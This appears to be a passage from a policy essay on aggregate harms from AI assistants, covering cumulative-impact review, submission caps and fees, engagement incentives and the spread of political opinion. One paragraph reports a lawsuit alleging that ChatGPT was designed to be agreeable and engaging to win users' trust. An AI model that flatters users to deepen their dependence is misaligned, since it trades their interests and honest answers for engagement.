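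Most drug monitoring looks for harm to the person who takes the drug. Antibiotics are a closer parallel to aggregate harm from AI, since each prescription may be right for the patient while all of them together encourage resistant bacteria. Officials have had some success in reducing prescribing by using data that no single doctor has. In a trial published in *The Lancet* in 2016, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues had England's chief medical officer write to practices that prescribed unusually many antibiotics, telling them how they compared with others nearby. Over six months, prescribing was 3.3 per cent lower than in similar practices that had not received the letter.

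American environmental law once addressed accumulation more directly. Under rules from 1978, a federal agency planning a project had to consider its effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. According to the rules, serious damage could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". For example, an agency could not dismiss the loss of one small wetland if developers were draining many others nearby.

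Applied to AI, the same principle would require a developer to assess its careers advice together with its rivals' advice. That is the right assessment for the accountancy case, but it would be harder to make because competitors' conversations are not on public record, as wetlands and building permits mostly are. The American rule also only required agencies to study effects, so an agency that had considered the damage could still go ahead.

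The first Trump administration removed the requirement in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and the second Trump administration repealed all the White House regulations that contained it in 2025. That year, the Supreme Court also ruled that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The underlying statute still requires agencies to consider a project's reasonably foreseeable effects. Critics of the old system made the serious complaint that full reviews took four and a half years on average. A similar review of every change to an AI model would be unworkable, so any such duty would have to be limited to major changes or to effects that monitoring had already detected.

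### Changing defaults, volume and public channels

Once someone has found a harmful pattern, the person who found it is often not the one who can correct it.

| Possible change | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| How an assistant answers by default | The developer, and businesses that adapt its model |
| How much text one user can generate | The developer, but only for its own service |
| How many submissions one person may make, and at what price | The institution, within limits set by law |
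| How officials gather evidence and opinions | The institution, or the legislature that sets its procedures |

Changing an assistant's defaults can help with harms that come from similar answers or from dependence. A developer could have its assistant spread career recommendations across several professions, or ask students for their own attempt before solving a problem. OpenAI's version for teenagers shows that a company can set different defaults for a whole group. But businesses that build on a model can often change its instructions, and users who dislike a default can switch to another assistant.

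Changes to defaults do little to reduce volume, because even excellent letters can fill a queue. A developer could limit how much each user generates, but this would also affect people writing novels or computer code, and users could switch to another service. The institution that receives the letters can set a much more precise limit. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, citing AI as a reason, capped research grant applications at six a year for each lead scientist, after receiving more than 40 from one scientist in a single round. Few scientists had been submitting more than six a year, so the cap limited the heaviest users without affecting most applicants.

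A fee could instead charge each sender for the delay their submission causes others. In the earlier example of an office that can handle 100 submissions a day, if each day of waiting costs people £2, that fee would be £9.50 when 95 arrive daily but only 42p when 80 arrive. But a fee that deters a poor applicant may not deter a company. After Britain began charging up to £1,200 to bring an employment claim in 2013, claims fell by about two-thirds and the share that succeeded did not rise. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they prevented access to justice.

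Officials can also survey people instead of relying on the submissions they receive. In the waste plant consultation, they could survey a random sample of 1,000 people from the wider public and another of 300 from the 1,000 neighbours, and ask both groups how strongly they feel. The public sample would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points however many letters an assistant wrote. Officials could still read the letters for facts they had missed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend new channels for public deliberation, and simulations to find out in advance how institutions fail under pressure. These reforms would work whichever model people used, but an agency may need new legislation before it can replace an open consultation.

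### When less use means less income

Some corrections would cost developers money. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage them to spend time with other people. In their trial, people assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 11 per cent longer each day than those assigned the neutral voice. A company that sells advertising has a reason to prefer the engaging voice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it would extend advertising in ChatGPT to users across Europe.

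The incentive depends on how people pay. When a subscriber pays a fixed monthly price, every answer adds to the company's costs, so the company may gain if she uses it less but keeps subscribing. A business that pays for each piece of text brings in more revenue as it hands over more work. Companies also want to avoid lawsuits. The Indian Express reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust. No court has ruled on those claims. Such cases are more likely to deter harm to identifiable people than harm spread across a profession or an electorate, where no particular victim can show what one company's answers did.

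Competition makes restraint harder, since a company that limits dependence on its own product may lose users to one that does not. A rule for every large provider would reduce that problem. Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment, but the law does not define how much use is too much. To judge that, regulators would need evidence on outcomes, gathered by people whose income does not depend on the answer.

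### Deciding what the spread of opinion should be

Overloaded offices and lost skills have fairly clear measures of success, such as shorter waits or better unaided work, but it is much less clear what success would mean for public opinion. Suppose 70 per cent of voters oppose a tax, 20 per cent support it and 10 per cent want a different one. If an assistant gives the three positions equal space, the smallest group gets more than three times its share. If it allocates space in proportion to support, it may strengthen the majority. Restoring the spread of opinion from before chatbots would mean assuming that the newspapers and parties of that time were a neutral influence.

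Preserving any particular spread of opinion could also prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons. If accurate answers persuade many opponents that the tax would cost them less than they thought, the majority against it will shrink, and a developer that wanted to restore that majority would have to mislead people. Governments are poorly placed to choose the target spread instead, because those in power have the most to gain from influencing voters.

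A developer can avoid part of this problem by correcting its own influence without aiming for a particular outcome. If its model's answers about an election tend to begin with the economy, it can randomize the order of issues so that no candidate regularly benefits. It still has to choose which issues to include, but it can publish the list and let parties, researchers and users dispute it. British broadcasting rules are roughly similar in that they require impartial coverage of political controversies but set no target for what viewers should believe.

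Even this limited correction is less justified when people can easily find other views. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several developers, so that one company's values do not spread through every public service. Assistants with different leanings could similarly protect public debate without anyone deciding the right balance, but only if people use more than one or divide roughly evenly among them.
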